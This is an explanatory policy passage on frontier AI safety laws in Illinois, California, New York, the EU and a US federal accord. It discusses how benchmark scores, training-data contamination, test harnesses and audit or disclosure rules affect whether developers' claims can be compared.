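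In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states' laws share one core template, but Illinois' SB 315 adds two useful features. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". From 2028, it also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) singles out the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

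The Illinois auditor can read unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept payment that depends on the findings. But the auditor checks only whether the developer complied with the law. If a developer sets a weak capability threshold, tests its model in a poor harness and follows its own framework, the auditor could find that it complied.

The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method.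 Each company could therefore hire a different auditor, and each auditor could run different tests.

| Rule | Training data | Architecture | Test conditions | Who receives it | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | Type, origin, amount and selection | Design and number of parameters | Testing process and results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
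| EU AI Act, training summary | Main sources and a broad size range | Nothing | Nothing | The public | August 2025 |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | As in the Act, on a standard form | As in the Act, on a standard form | Methods, results and samples from safety tests | Mainly the AI Office | August 2025 |
| California training-data law | Documentation of the data used | Nothing | Nothing | The public | January 2026 |
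| California SB 53 | Nothing | Types of output only | Summaries of risk assessments and results | The public, with redactions | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 bills) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing directly | Would regulate certifiers and auditors | No date for disclosures |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing | Types of output only | Largely as in California | The public, with redactions | January 2027 |
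| Illinois SB 315 | Nothing | Types of output only | As in California, but machine-readable | The public, with redactions; auditors see everything relevant | Audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specified | Each company's own auditor | September 2026 |

### Constraints the public still can't check

None of these rules requires developers to tell the public how many of a test's questions were in the training data, or how much other training material resembled the test. The AI Office could ask about both, because developers must describe their training data in the documentation. But a developer can describe a dataset's origin and size without searching it for a particular benchmark's questions, so the office might have to ask for a new search.

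The harness and reasoning budget are no easier to check, because the American states require only summaries of risk assessments, which can leave both out. The rules also concentrate on catastrophic risk, so they hardly apply to the mathematics and programming scores that dominate rankings. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. That ban doesn't cover a flattering comparison on a programming test, although laws against misleading advertising may apply.

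Unannounced updates can also escape disclosure. A developer must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but it decides which modifications are substantial, using a method described in its own framework. Companies that run other developers' models may have no disclosure duties. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's law doesn't count a company that only hosts models as a frontier developer. Yet the choice of host can greatly change a model's score, as it did for GLM-4.6.

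### What technical standards would record

Laws usually leave such details to technical standards, which experts and companies can revise more easily than legislatures can revise laws. NIST is the main standards body in the United States. In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST calls on organisations to document their test sets, metrics and testing tools. In January 2026 it issued a draft guide on how to choose automated benchmarks for language models, run them and report the results. Both documents are voluntary.

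European standards have more legal force. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes the process. The Commission asks two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard that supports a particular part of a law. A joint committee drafts it, consultants check that each clause matches a legal requirement, and the national standards bodies vote. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding part of the law, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Companies then have a strong reason to run their tests in the same way.

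Bisconti and Galisai describe what such a standard could require of testers and developers. For a baseline measurement, the tester would fix the software versions and the random seeds, which are the numbers that control a model's random choices. The tester would then vary the conditions and record how much the results change. Safety scores would come with confidence intervals and the variation between runs and hardware setups. The developer would document the model's architecture, training methods and data, list the functions it hasn't tested yet, and supply a packaged test environment so that others could rerun the test.

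Bisconti and Galisai also explain why such standards are hard to write for AI. A standard normally describes a method that independent laboratories can follow to get the same result, but the same model can give different answers to the same question. Fixing the random seeds solves this in a laboratory, but it makes the test less like real use, where load and hardware vary. They therefore want a standard to define how much a measured property may vary between runs, rather than require identical outputs.

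Developers change their models often, and a full set of tests may cost too much to repeat after every update. Many developers also use data that others collected, sometimes with poor documentation. A standard that required complete control over the data would therefore block legitimate work, but one that left the data out would omit one of the main causes of a model's behaviour.

A general standard also can't set the score that counts as good enough. Bisconti and Galisai note that an error rate acceptable for moderating online posts would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They want general standards to define the methods and separate standards for each sector to set the thresholds. Computer security experts would therefore have to set a 50% threshold for hacking skills, and choose the harness along with it.

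A standard that only required testers to record their settings would still be an improvement, since Reuel and colleagues found basic settings missing from nearly all the results they examined. But recording the settings doesn't make two scores comparable. If model A's developer used 100,000 reasoning tokens per question and model B's used 20,000, a reader can learn from a complete record that the comparison is unfair, but not which model would score higher in a fair one.

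### Who decides what counts as a fair test

In the threshold example, whoever chooses the harness decides whether A has to meet the duty. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that AI companies have gained this kind of power by presenting evaluations as if they were neutral standards.

A standard usually means a technical procedure that relevant experts have agreed on, normally through a recognised body with rules about who takes part. In other fields the standard comes first, and an evaluation then checks whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluation often comes first and takes the standard's place. A company writes a test of child safety or election misinformation and publishes its score, and policymakers begin to treat the company as an expert on that subject, even though nobody outside it has agreed that the test measures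 the right thing. Companies can also pick the tests that suit them, because many are available and there is no consensus on which to use.

One of Abdu and Jacobs's examples is the testimony of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to a US Senate subcommittee. Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes, said the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for more money for measurement. In their reading, the comparison makes testing look like the proper way to govern AI, while the immaturity of the tests becomes a reason to delay regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) makes the related argument that companies use benchmarks and other safety techniques to draw regulators away from mandatory rules and towards voluntary standards.

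Their evidence is mainly statements by companies, officials and evaluators. It shows how people talk about evaluations, but not how much that talk changed any particular law. Amodei was also right that the tests were immature, whatever his motives. Three states have since passed mandatory laws, so the companies' arguments didn't prevent regulation.

But those laws fit the argument in another way, because they let each developer define its own thresholds and choose its own tests. Under the White House accord, the companies will meet to set their own standards. Developers are also drafting legislation. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a complete blueprint for federal rules in June 2026, when Washington was looking for one.

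It would be hard to keep the companies out altogether because they have much of the expertise, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. Mueller and Yoo (2025) are more optimistic about private standards, whose challenges they call "surmountable". Abdu and Jacobs note that industry has had too much influence over traditional standards as well, and that powerful companies sometimes push for complicated standards because smaller competitors can't afford to meet them. They recommend agreeing on the standard before writing the evaluation, and giving a say to experts in the harm concerned and to the people affected. Comparisons between developers would already benefit from a more modest rule that no company whose model is in the test should choose the harness alone.

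### The case against disclosure and the case for it

Developers most often object that their methods are trade secrets. A data recipe may take a company years of experiments to develop, and a rival that reads it can use it without repeating them. In December 2025 xAI sued California over the state's training-data law, arguing that it forces the company to give up trade secrets. SB 53 and SB 315 both let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish, but developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

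Publishing a list of training data can also expose a developer to copyright claims by giving plaintiffs evidence. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The legal risk explains why companies resist disclosure, but it is a weak reason for the public to accept secrecy, since the people whose work is in the data have a legitimate interest in knowing it was used.

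The security objection to disclosure is stronger. Details of a model's filters can help attackers get around them, and a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapons test could be dangerous. McCandlish also worries that disclosure could help rivals speed up, which is a serious concern for anyone who thinks AI development is already moving too fast.

Customers and regulators, however, already act on the scores, and they can't tell what the scores mean without knowing the test conditions. Disclosure also lets outsiders find mistakes, such as tests that reject correct answers. It helps honest developers too, because they currently can't prove that their scores owe less to practice than their rivals' scores do. IBM ranked first in the Transparency Index and is still in business, but it isn't competing for the top of the performance rankings, where secrets are probably worth more.

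The objections to disclosure apply mostly to how a developer built its model, and much less to how it tested the model. A rival learns almost nothing about building a model from how many reasoning tokens a model used on a mathematics test, or from learning that an older model answered 8% of the questions. Disclosing the percentage of test questions that appear in the training data would also give little away, because that figure doesn't reveal a training recipe or identify a copyrighted book. The main difficulty is searching trillions of tokens to calculate it. A regulator who wants comparable scores can therefore ask for a good deal of information before settling the argument about trade secrets.

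### Public reports, confidential files and attested answers

Public disclosure would let the most people compare developers, provided that every developer answered the same questions in the same form. Current reports don't meet that condition. A program could collect every machine-readable summary that Illinois requires, but the summaries would cover different tests and thresholds. Developers can also redact the parts most needed for comparison.

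Developers can disclose more with less risk if they give the information to a regulator in confidence. The EU's AI Office can request the same documentation from every developer that sells models in Europe, so it is probably in the best position to compare their models. It would still need staff who can run the models, because documents don't show how a model would perform in another harness.

The public, however, would learn only what the regulator chose or was allowed to publish. California's annual report on serious safety incidents must contain only "anonymized and aggregated" information, so it can't be used to compare companies. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York exempts incident reports and assessments of internal risks from public-records requests.

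The federal government has made even its procedure for reviewing models before release confidential. Newsday (2026) reported that an executive order of June 2026 lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked President Trump in a September letter to publish the framework for these reviews. Until the government publishes it, outsiders can't tell whether different developers' models get the same tests.

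A third approach is to have each developer publish answers to a few specific questions, and have an independent auditor confirm them from the company's private records. For a given test, the questions might be these:

- What share of the test's questions did a specified search find in the training data?
- Did the developer release exactly the model it tested?
- Which harness, tools and reasoning budget did it use?
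- What share of the answers came from another model, and how many requests did filters block?
- How many versions of the model did the developer try on this test before publishing a score?

Answers to these questions would let an outsider correct some comparisons without seeing any training data. In the earlier example, models A and B scored 82 and 74 on a public programming test, but A's lead on unseen questions could have been anywhere from 5.7 to 11.7 points because the models' exposure to the test was unknown. If auditors confirm that 10% of the questions were in A's training data and 2% were in B's, the same formula and assumptions give success rates of 80.6% and 73.6% on unseen questions, a lead of 7 points for A.

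Attested answers show whether a test needs to be rerun, but they don't remove the uncertainty about the harness without a rerun. Illinois already has most of what attestation requires, since its auditors must be independent and can read unredacted material. The state would have to extend its audits, which cover compliance with the law, to the accuracy of particular claims about test results. Cryptographic proofs like those Bucknall and colleagues examined could confirm which model gave the answers, but they are currently too slow for long tests.

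Disclosure rules need precise questions. If developers must search their training data only for exact copies of test questions, one whose data contain reworded copies can truthfully report zero. Practice for a test is harder to define. One company could describe 600,000 mathematics exercises as teaching mathematics, while another could report the same exercises as test preparation. It would be safer to ask how many training examples have four lettered options, or how many are mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. These counts would cover only some kinds of practice, but they would be comparable between companies.
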